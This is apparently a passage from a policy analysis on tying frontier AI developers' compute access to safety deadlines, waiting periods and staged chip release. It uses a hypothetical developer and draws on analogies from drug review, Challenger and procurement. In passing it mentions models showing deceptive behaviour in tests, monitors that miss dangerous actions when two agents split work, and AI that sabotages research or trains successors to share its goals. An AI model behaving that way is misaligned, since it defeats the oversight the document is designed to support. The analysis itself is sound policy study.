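Anthropic doesn't appear to be close to that position. It has about $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi, enough for three and a half years of SpaceX rent at the full rate. But Yeni Şafak puts the payments it must make regardless of business conditions at $417 billion or more, so it needs its revenue to keep growing. However, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its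 directors could therefore defend a costly delay more easily than those of an ordinary company, though they don't have to choose one.

Lenders also have a growing stake in the timetable. In June 2026 a group including Apollo, Blackstone and Broadcom announced a platform seeking about $35 billion in debt to supply Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of computing capacity. A separate company buys the chips and leases the capacity to Anthropic, and the lenders rely on those lease payments. Tech Times points out that a slowdown could upset the assumptions behind the repayments, so each such deal adds parties that gain from continued growth.

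Some providers are under more pressure than their customers. Neoclouds depend on repeated borrowing, and by November investors had become nervous about them. Mint reports that bonds CoreWeave had issued in September were trading at 67 cents on the dollar, and that the head of Nebius, another neocloud, described some sources of capital as "temporarily closed". A provider in that position can't leave 100,000 chips idle while an assessor runs another month of tests, so it will want a quick verdict.

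A provider can extend a deadline in its own contract by writing Alder a letter. But Alder or the provider would need lenders' consent to postpone a loan payment, and lenders have no particular interest in a better safety case and may have payments of their own to make. If the provider extends the milestone but the loan payments are still due on the original dates, Alder may therefore gain much less time than it appears to.

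## What deadlines have done in drug review, engineering, procurement and AI

If the model of Alder's last day is right, work should pile up just before a deadline, and more of it should be unfinished. Drug regulation is a good place to check, because regulators record the date of every approval and a drug's flaws tend to become known in the years afterwards.

### Drug approvals just before a review deadline

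Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing new drugs, and critics had complained since the 1970s that it was too slow. Congress then passed a law that requires drug companies to pay fees towards the cost of reviews. In return, the FDA has to finish nine out of ten reviews by a deadline. The deadline for urgent drugs is six months after the application. For other drugs it was twelve months at first and ten after 1997. The FDA stood to lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets.

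The deadlines clearly affected the timing of FDA drug approvals. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Once the deadlines applied, an urgent drug still under review was eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Before the law, approvals had been less common in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth. The pattern for ordinary drugs is weaker. After 1997, they were about twice as likely to be approved in the month before the deadline as in the month after it, but that difference could be due to chance.

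Researchers disagree about whether drugs approved just before the deadline were less safe. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that 14% of these drugs were later withdrawn from the market or given a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA then found errors in their data. Carpenter conceded that the team had left out four or five warnings, said that the FDA had missed some too, and published new figures. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the new figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others.

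The correction reduced the ratio from nearly five to three. The finding also rests on few cases, since the percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If four of the 13 were mistakes, the difference would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Carpenter and a different team studied the question again, using 337 drugs. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning compared with other drugs, and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 4% of other drugs received a new warning, about 12% of drugs approved near the deadline would have received one.

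Risky drugs may simply reach the deadline more often, because drugs that raise hard questions take longer to review. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the urgency of the drug, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. Their comparison group also includes drugs approved after the deadline, which had taken even longer. These precautions help, but they can't rule out unrecorded differences between the drugs.

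Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had challenged the 2008 figures, disputed the later study too. *Time Enough for Safety*, which he wrote with Schick and Lanthier, argues that it also contains clear errors and leaves out obvious explanations. With cleaned data and more controls, the paper finds no robust or statistically significant link. FDA officials also examined more than 200 drugs submitted after November 1997 and found that closeness to the deadline didn't predict a later warning or withdrawal, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation.

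That second result is weaker than it sounds, because only 11 of the drugs left the market for safety reasons. If 28% of the drugs won approval near the deadline, as in the revised 2008 data, chance alone would put about three of the 11 in that group. If the deadline doubled the risk, the expected number would be only about five. With so few withdrawals, the study can't reliably distinguish a doubled risk from no change. It had more data on warnings, which 30 of the drugs received.

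Regulators also seem to rush when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 18.64% of approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the share of an average month. Approvals also bunched at the ends of months. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in Asia. Differences between the drugs are unlikely to follow national holidays so closely, so a better explanation is that officials like to finish pending work before a break.

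Drugs approved in these rushes had more reports of hospitalisation, life-threatening reactions and death. The December drugs didn't look more novel or difficult, and application dates for some of the US drugs showed no sign that companies had timed their submissions to get a December decision. Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate from these patterns that rushed review causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. But reports of side effects are an imperfect measure, because widely used drugs get more of them. The deaths also have to be weighed against the benefits to patients who get a drug sooner. Some haste could even be beneficial if regulators are normally too cautious.

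The deadlines certainly changed the timing of approvals, and they probably let through some drugs or labels that a slower review would have improved. The size of that second effect is very uncertain.

Carpenter and colleagues' explanation would also apply to Alder's assessor. A missed deadline is obvious at once, while a bad approval may take years to come to light, if it ever does. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that work in the final weeks of a review suffers most, because that is when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the warnings on the label. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of this kind of rush. For Alder, the equivalent of the label would be the conditions attached to an approval, such as which tools the model may use and who must monitor it. An assessor who ran short of time might do all the main tests and still write those conditions badly.

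A deadline might put more pressure on safety assessors than on the FDA. Cohen and colleagues put the FDA's workload at 100 to 150 new-drug applications a year, so it can finish several late and still meet a 90% target. An assessor with five safety cases a year would miss that target with one late review. The FDA's deadlines also came with funding for more reviewers, so a law that gave assessors 60 days without funding extra staff could do more harm than the drug law did.

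### Schedule pressure before the Challenger launch

Unlike the FDA, which was checking other people's work, the engineers and managers who launched the space shuttle *Challenger* were trying to keep to their own schedule. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate.

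The Rogers Commission devoted a chapter to pressure on the shuttle programme. In 1985 NASA had projected 24 flights a year by 1990, a target the commission concluded had been plainly unrealistic well before the Challenger accident. Trying to meet it had cut into crew training, left too few spare parts and diverted staff to the needs of the next flight. Engineers had also found damage to the seals after several earlier flights. In 1985 NASA formally restricted launches because of this problem, then waived the restriction for each launch that followed.

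On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12°C), the lowest temperature they had experience with. NASA officials objected strongly, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, talked among themselves and reversed the recommendation. It was about 36 degrees (2°C) when the shuttle took off. The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position against its engineers' views to accommodate a major customer.

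Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that his side had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they would have had to show it was safe. The burden of proof could shift in the same way for a safety case. In March, Alder has to convince the assessor, but on 29 June, with 100,000 chips at stake, the assessor might feel that only definite proof of danger could justify a refusal.

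This case only partly resembles Alder's deadline, because NASA could have waited for warmer weather. It had already postponed the flight several times. Later in the schedule, two probes bound for Jupiter had to leave in May 1986 or wait more than a year, but no single date forced the launch on 28 January. The commission also found no outside pressure behind the decision, despite rumours about the White House.

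The Challenger disaster alone can't show how often schedule pressure leads to disaster. NASA had made many flights under similar pressure that ended safely, and no commission studied those. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), puts more weight on how NASA gradually came to regard damaged seals as normal than on schedule pressure. If she is right, a relaxed schedule might not have prevented the accident, because managers would still have thought the risk acceptable.

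The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 is some evidence that the schedule matters as well. NASA had promised to launch a major section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. Insulating foam had come off during an earlier launch, and NASA kept flying without solving the problem. Foam then damaged *Columbia*'s wing, and seven more people died. The board that investigated concluded that the date had begun to influence managers' decisions. It also found, much as Vaughan had, that they had become used to losing foam. Schedules may do harm mainly by discouraging people from reopening questions they have already settled.

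### Budgets that expire at the end of the year

The statistical evidence on expiry dates is better. Most US federal agencies lose any money they haven't committed by the end of the financial year. They don't know what they will need, so they hold some back for emergencies and have to spend it quickly if none comes. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) tested whether this rush leads to poor purchases. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Expiring Budgets and Spending Sprees*, the study's data cover $2.6 trillion of federal purchases from 2004 to 2009.

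Agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the year as in an average week, or nearly 9% of the year's purchases. Liebman and Mahoney measured quality using ratings of information technology projects worth $130 billion. In an earlier version of their paper (2013), they reported that year-end projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to score below the middle of the scale.

One agency could keep its unspent technology money for the following year, and it had neither a year-end rush nor a drop in the quality of its year-end technology projects. This is consistent with expiring budgets causing both problems at other agencies, rather than those agencies simply leaving their less important projects until last. However, an agency with this privilege might also be unusually well run. In a model fitted to the data, letting agencies keep unspent money raised the value they got from their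 budgets by up to 13%, and partial versions of the reform achieved much of the gain.

Computing time is even more perishable than a budget, because an unused hour can't be recovered. If Alder's provider gave 90 days' notice on 100,000 B300s, Alder would have about $1.6 billion of computing time left, at the late-November price. It would be tempted to start any training run that fitted into those 90 days, including one whose safety plan was half written. The temptation would be weaker if Alder could resell the time or use it to serve customers.

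However, year-end rushes usually lead to waste, and most badly planned training runs would probably also be wasteful rather than dangerous. Ratings of government projects show that people choose worse projects as the year-end deadline nears, but they can't show whether developers would choose more dangerous training runs.

### Cutting trees and buying chips before a rule applies

The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pine trees in the south-eastern United States. The Endangered Species Act protects it, so once it settles on a piece of land, the owner may lose the right to cut the timber. An owner can avoid this risk by cutting the pines while they are still young.

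Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, found that the law had given some landowners a reason to destroy the woodpecker habitat it was meant to protect. In more than 1,000 North Carolina forest plots between 1984 and 1990, owners were more likely to harvest a plot, and to harvest its trees younger, the closer it was to woodpeckers.

A developer whose next training run will soon need a safety case has the same incentive to start early. The landowners, though, feared a bird that could arrive at any time, not a fixed date, because the Act was already in force. Their situation is closer to a rule that applies when a model reaches a capability threshold. A developer that saw its model approaching the threshold might try to finish the run before the rule applied, or avoid measuring the ability too carefully. Early training runs are also harder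 for researchers to detect than early logging.

Buyers of AI chips have reacted in much the same way. In October 2022 the United States barred exports of Nvidia's best chips to China, and Nvidia designed a slower one, the A800, that it could still sell there. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of Nvidia's chips for 2024. They did so partly because they feared the United States would tighten the rules again, which it did in October 2023.

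Those rules were due to take effect after 30 days. Within a week, the government told Nvidia that the restrictions on its most powerful chips applied immediately, which left buyers almost no time to bring forward more deliveries. But they had already been buying for months because they expected a rule, and no effective date could have prevented that.

It is hard to say how much of the $5 billion was stockpiling, because ChatGPT had come out less than a year earlier and companies all over the world were ordering as many chips as they could get. The companies were also buying equipment, whereas a developer that rushed to beat a safety rule would be skipping work, but the two problems are connected. If a developer expects its access to compute to depend on safety results starting next July, it has a good reason to buy two years' supply in June. The condition will then have little effect on it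 until the chips are out of date. The developer might not be able to buy that many chips in a market as tight as that of early 2026, but it might with the surplus of late 2026.

The November 2026 BIS rule avoids part of this problem by giving operators no permanent exemption for having started early. A safety condition that covered chips a developer already had would likewise remove most of the reason to hoard them, although a threat to switch off chips in use is harder to believe.

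### Shortened testing at OpenAI and a release that slipped

Most of the evidence from AI companies comes from what employees have told reporters. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it "failed" its first test*, that safety staff had felt pressed to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks so that OpenAI could release GPT-4o on schedule in May. They had done the tests in a single week, and the company had sent out invitations to the launch party before it knew the results.

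OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners on safety, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It pointed to extensive testing inside and outside the company, and said it had held back some features for further work. A member of the testing team told the Post that the tests had been sufficient but hadn't been done in the best way, and that the company was rethinking its approach.

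*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, April 2025) reported, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, and that some testers of its o3 model had less than a week before the planned release. Testers of GPT-4 had six months. One of them said that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

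OpenAI answered that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That may be true of tests that a computer can run overnight, but it is less convincing for the kind of danger that took a person two months to notice, because faster computers don't make a tester think of an unusual attack sooner.

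These reports are credible, since OpenAI confirmed the pressure in the first case and didn't claim in the second that testers had as long as before. They show that a launch date can shorten testing, but not that the shorter tests missed anything serious. Both reports are also old, and OpenAI has since changed its procedures and models and twice paused training in 2026.

The clearest recent case suggests that commercial deadlines do not always override safety tests at AI companies. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but dropped that date in September because its tests had found deceptive behaviour.

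Several things made it easier. OpenAI had chosen the date itself and could change it without asking anyone. GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only weeks earlier, so customers already had a very strong model to pay for. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, another scandal would also have been unusually damaging. None of this would necessarily help Alder on 30 June, because its provider sets the date and Alder loses all the new chips if it is a day late.

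The kind of result testers report also seems to matter. OpenAI released the original GPT-6 Astra despite its testers' inconclusive verdict, while the release of GPT-6.1 stopped after a plainly bad finding. Two decisions are very few to generalise from, and the models differed. But one would expect a deadline to do harm this way at a company with reasonable managers. They will rarely ignore clear evidence of danger to save a month, but they may well proceed when the evidence is unclear, as more of it will be after shorter testing.

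### Release dates and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act could be used to test whether developers rush to release models before a safety rule applies. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots, began to apply on 2 August 2025. For models already on the European market before that date, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A developer with a model almost ready in July 2025 could therefore gain two years by releasing it a little early.

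Nobody appears to have shown that any developer rushed a release to get the extra time. The best-known releases of that summer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August, came just too late to qualify for it as new models. If the two companies had cared much about the extra time, they would presumably have tried to release a few days earlier. They may have thought the duties light, expected little enforcement in the first year, or planned to comply anyway.

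A rush could have happened elsewhere without anyone noticing, because there are so few frontier releases to count. If the leading developers together released 20 important models a year at random times, a given month would have four or more releases about 9% of the time, so even a busy July would be weak evidence of a rush. A better test would compare the dates on which each model became available inside and outside Europe, since only a European release could qualify for the extra time.

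Developers can also respond to European rules by withholding products from Europe. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. A compute condition would be harder to avoid, because a developer can do without European customers for a while but can't train a frontier model without chips.

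### The missing evidence on compute

No published study appears to have measured the effect of a safety deadline when a developer's access to compute depends on meeting it, and there have been hardly any cases to study. Musk gave no date in his statement about reclaiming SpaceX's chips, the large investment deals reward developers for using more compute, and export licences depend on who owns the customer.

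Operators that rent compute to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain their BIS licences, and this deadline is the nearest thing to an experiment. The condition concerns nationality, so the results won't show whether anyone skimped on safety tests. They could show whether applications arrive in the last few weeks and whether BIS approves those faster, or with fewer questions, than earlier ones. For that, BIS would have to publish when it received and decided each application, which it could do without naming the companies.

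## Waiting periods, extensions and staged access

A contract can include both a deadline, which penalizes a developer for finishing late, and a waiting period, which removes the reward for finishing early. The two affect safety work quite differently.

### What a minimum wait does to haste

Suppose competitors are close behind Alder, so access to the chips, worth 100 units in the earlier model, loses 5 units of value for each month of delay. Careful safety tests would take three months, and hurried tests would take one. Without a waiting period, Alder gains 10 units by hurrying, because it gets the chips two months sooner. If the contract bars Alder from using any new chips for 90 days after its request, hurrying gains it nothing, because it can start using them on the same day either way.

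A wait removes the reward for haste only if it lasts about as long as the careful work. If the tests need five months and the wait is 90 days, Alder still gains 10 by squeezing them into three months, just as it would with no wait. At the model's assumed rate of progress, Alder has a 53% chance of being ready within three months and a 78% chance within six, so a 90-day wait would remove the reward for haste in only about half of cases. A longer wait would remove it in more cases but hold up developers that were ready long before the wait ended. A wait also doesn't help at the end of the contract, because an unready Alder faces the same gamble on 30 June whether or not it had to wait until April.

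Alder may also try to start the waiting period early. If the 90 days run from its request, it will file as soon as it can, for a model it has hardly designed, and perhaps file a few more requests in case its plans change. The provider could require enough detail in each request that a substantially different model would need a new one. If the waiting period starts when training ends, a developer gains by declaring a model finished early and describing all later work on it as minor adjustment.

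A waiting period gives a developer time but no reason to spend that time on safety, so it usually needs a milestone as well.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day rule

Anthropic described both kinds of restraint on 30 November 2026. It had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay is at least six weeks, that no safety incident prompted it, and that Anthropic will extend it if its safety and security progress is unsatisfactory by January. Because the start depends on results, this is a safety milestone rather than a waiting period, although Anthropic alone decides whether the results are good enough.

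According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company says it has used the time to move dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. It says it has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and now checks whether major new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training.

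Two other delays are easy to confuse with this one. Anthropic paused the general release of some new models until it could improve the software that detects misuse, and it limited its own employees' use of another model while it strengthened its controls. The six weeks apply to pretraining, although Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applies them to the release. Customers hardly noticed a slowdown, since Claude Opus 5.5 went on sale on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

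The second restraint is a true waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt, so safety researchers get the best model two weeks before capabilities researchers. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls the rule an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later.

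A fourteen-day wait between generations is very short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026), who thinks Anthropic should abandon the project altogether, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it. The rule would then add 84 days. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers and older models keep working during each wait. Amodei argues that a short wait at least stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. But if a GPT-4 tester was right that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months, two weeks may be too short to learn whether a model can be trusted with that job.

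### Sixty to ninety days, or nine months

Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait on every frontier company, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. During that time, nobody could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. He aims to find a line between routine uses of AI, such as writing code to filter training data, and a future AI that builds its successor without any human understanding the process. Anthropic has not adopted this longer wait on its own, which Häggström considers indefensible for a company that takes the danger seriously.

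A waiting period restrains a developer more if the developer finishes new models more often. If it finishes a better model every 70 days, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of capability research 20% of the time, and a 60-day wait does so about 86% of the time. With a 90-day wait, the developer can never use its newest model for this research, because it finishes the next one before the wait ends.

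The word "significantly" could let a developer improve its models in ten small steps, none of them significant, without ever having to wait. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period instead of with its immediate predecessor.

The AI Futures Project suggests a much stricter version, in which only models that finished training at least nine months ago, or some similar period, may conduct or assist AI research. If a developer finished a new model every 70 days, it would have three or four that were too new to use for this. The rule would become more restrictive as progress sped up, because a nine-month-old model would then be further behind the newest one. A constant limit on research compute, by contrast, has most of its effect early. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development also have less reason to object to the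 nine-month rule, as they should expect it to have little effect.

Under the rule, the public would probably get each model before its developer could use it for research, so outsiders would have months to discover its faults. The rule would also postpone the day when a model is capable enough to sabotage that research or to train its successor to share its own goals. The group would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. Auditors would still have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research.

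Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose post Willison (2026) reproduces, proposed a rule based on rank instead of age. The company with the top model would not use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. Howard argues that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. That seems wrong, because the second-placed company could use the top model to build a better one, and the two could keep overtaking each other. Howard does not want a slowdown, and his point was that a company asking for one should start with itself.

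### What an outside evaluator could confirm

Tech Trenches complains that outsiders cannot verify the dates of Anthropic's delay. The same is true of the 14-day rule, since Amodei's essay does not say that anyone checks which jobs used the new model. The delay has slightly better support, because Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had put off pretraining by more than a month. This persuades Tech Trenches that some part of the schedule did change.

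An evaluator inside the company could establish more. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models, but they don't need any of these to check a date. METR could compare schedules written before the decision with the record of when pretraining began. The compute provider's records could back this up.

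To check the 14-day rule, METR would need a list of every job that used the new model during those two weeks. If there were 1,000 jobs and 20 of them broke the rule, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of the 20 about 88% of the time. Recognising a sampled job as capability research would be as hard as it is under a limit on research compute.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. That is a strong objection to relying on them for a general verdict on safety, but it matters less here because checking a start date and a list of jobs is a small task.

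Publishing the findings should also be manageable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't make all its compute and training information public, partly because some of it is commercially sensitive. But METR could state that pretraining began in January and that it found no forbidden jobs in its sample, without revealing anything a competitor could use. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. METR's recent review ended on 29 October, before Anthropic announced the rule, so someone would have to conduct a new review.

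### Releasing the chips in stages

A waiting period does not change the gamble of submitting an unready system on the last day, but a contract can. In the model, this gamble has a 30% chance of gaining 100 and a 70% chance of losing 20, so its expected value is 16.

Staged release lowers *V*, the value at stake in one decision. If the provider divides the 100,000 chips into four lots worth 25 each and reviews each lot separately, submitting an unready system for one lot is worth 7.5 − 14 = −6.5, so Alder would rather keep working. Two lots of 50,000 would not be enough, since submitting an unready system would still be worth 15 − 14 = 1.

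This assumes that the lots are separate. If Alder also loses the other three lots by failing the first review, nearly the whole 100 is still at stake. The last lot may also be worth far more than the first, because a large training run may need all the chips at once. If the first three lots are worth 10 each and the last is worth 70, the gamble on the last is worth 21 − 14 = 7, so Alder again has an incentive to rush for that lot.

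Alder could start its training run on the early lots and then argue that refusing the rest would waste half-finished work. The provider could wait until Alder depended on the remaining chips and then raise the price. To prevent both, the contract could forbid training on the early lots and fix the price at the start.

### Extensions for reported problems

An extension raises the value of waiting on the last day. In the model, that value rises to 54 if Alder is certain of getting three more months. The contract could grant an extension automatically, without a fee, whenever Alder reported a real safety problem. Alder would then gain by disclosing a fault it might otherwise hide. The report should also lower *q*, the chance that an unready system passes, because the assessor would know where to look.

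Alder could abuse extensions by holding back a minor fault and reporting it when more time would be useful. If chips were scarce, it might also use repeated extensions to keep them while it decided whether it wanted them. An embedded evaluator could reproduce each fault and estimate how long the repair should take. The total extra time would also need a limit, even though Alder might rush again as the limit approached.

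### Access after a missed milestone

The provider could also give a developer that misses its milestone some of the new chips for serving customers and safety research. This changes the value of doing nothing on the last day, which was 0 in the model.

The effect of this fallback depends on who qualifies for it. Suppose it is worth 20 and Alder gets it only by admitting before the deadline that its system isn't ready. Admitting this is worth 20 and gambling is worth 16, so Alder admits it. If Alder would also get the fallback after a failed submission, the gamble is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (20 − 20) = 30, and Alder gambles. The fallback would then have to be worth more than 53 for Alder to admit that its system isn't ready.

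A developer that takes the risk and fails should therefore lose the fallback but keep the chips it already had, so that it can still serve its existing customers.

Like minimum compute shares, such access gives developers a reason to relabel capability research as safety work. It could also weaken Alder's incentive to finish the safety case. If the fallback is worth 20, finishing gains Alder 80 instead of 100, and if customers pay enough for the computing time, Alder might stop trying.

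### When the judge is late

If silence counts as approval, a slow assessor raises *q*. Suppose one review in five is late. An unready system then passes 20% of the time because the review is late and another 24% because the assessor misses the fault. Submitting it is worth 44 − 11 = 33, about twice as much as before. Alder could improve its chances further by sending the assessor thousands of pages in the last week.

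If the assessor's silence counts as refusal, the gamble is worth only about 9, but the rule also hurts careful developers. A ready system would fail one time in five, which cuts the value of submitting it from 100 to 76. Anyone who wanted to stop Alder, such as a provider that needed its chips back or an official who favoured a competitor, would only have to slow the assessor down.

It is probably better to extend the deadline by one day for each day the assessor is late. This doesn't change *q*, and the only harm to a careful developer is the delay. But an assessor who fears being blamed for a wrong decision might then never decide, so the case should pass to a second assessor after a fixed period.

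### A complete agreement for Alder

Alder's provider could combine these terms as follows.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any order beyond Alder's first 100,000 chips, and any training run above 10^26 operations on old or new chips |
| Evidence | A security audit, a safety case for the planned model, an embedded evaluator's reports, and the provider's records of chips and operations |
| Judge | A named assessor with no stake in either company, and a second in reserve |
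| Consequence | 25,000 chips after the security audit, for customers and safety work only. Acceptance of the safety case releases 25,000 more and permits training. Two further lots of 25,000 follow after 30 and 60 days, unless the evaluator reports an unresolved incident |
| Timetable | Request on 1 January 2027; no new chips before 1 April; safety case submitted by 1 May; verdict by 30 June. A confirmed problem extends the last date by the time needed for repair, up to 90 days in all. If the assessor is late, the date moves by the same number of days, and the second assessor takes over after 30 |

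Alder also leaves a deposit of $1.5 billion, about half the upfront payment estimated earlier. It loses both the deposit and its use of the first 25,000 chips if it submits a safety case that hides a fault it knew about.

Alder passes its security audit in March and receives the first 25,000 chips on 1 April. It submits its safety case on 1 May. On 8 June, its engineers discover that the monitors miss dangerous actions when two agents divide the work between them. Alder reports the fault the next day. The evaluator reproduces it within a week and agrees that the repair and a new test will delay the verdict from 30 June to 30 July.

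In the meantime, Alder uses the first lot to serve customers and to test the repaired monitors. The provider can rent out the other 75,000 chips by the week. If it gets only half the late-November index price, it loses about $194 million over the month, or 1.4% of three years' rent on those chips. It could cover one such delay by charging Alder 1.4% more from the start.

The assessor accepts the repaired safety case on 30 July. Alder receives 25,000 chips that day, another 25,000 on 29 August and the last on 28 September, each a month later than if it had met the original date. Under the simpler contract with a fixed deadline of 30 June, it would have received none. Its engineers might still have avoided looking for faults in June to have nothing to report, so the evaluator should run tests too.

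If the repair had failed, Alder would have reached the end of its extensions on 28 September with 75,000 chips at stake. Suppose those chips are worth 75 of the original 100 units, or $7.5 billion if access as a whole is worth $10 billion. If the evaluator can show from Alder's records that Alder knew about the fault, the deposit raises the cost of a failed submission from 20 units to 35. Submitting anyway would then be worth 22.5 − 24.5 = −2 units, before counting the loss of the first 25,000 chips, so Alder would do better to admit that it wasn't ready. The provider could rent the 75,000 chips to somebody else the next day. Alder would keep its first 25,000 for customers and safety work, and could make a new request with another 90-day wait.
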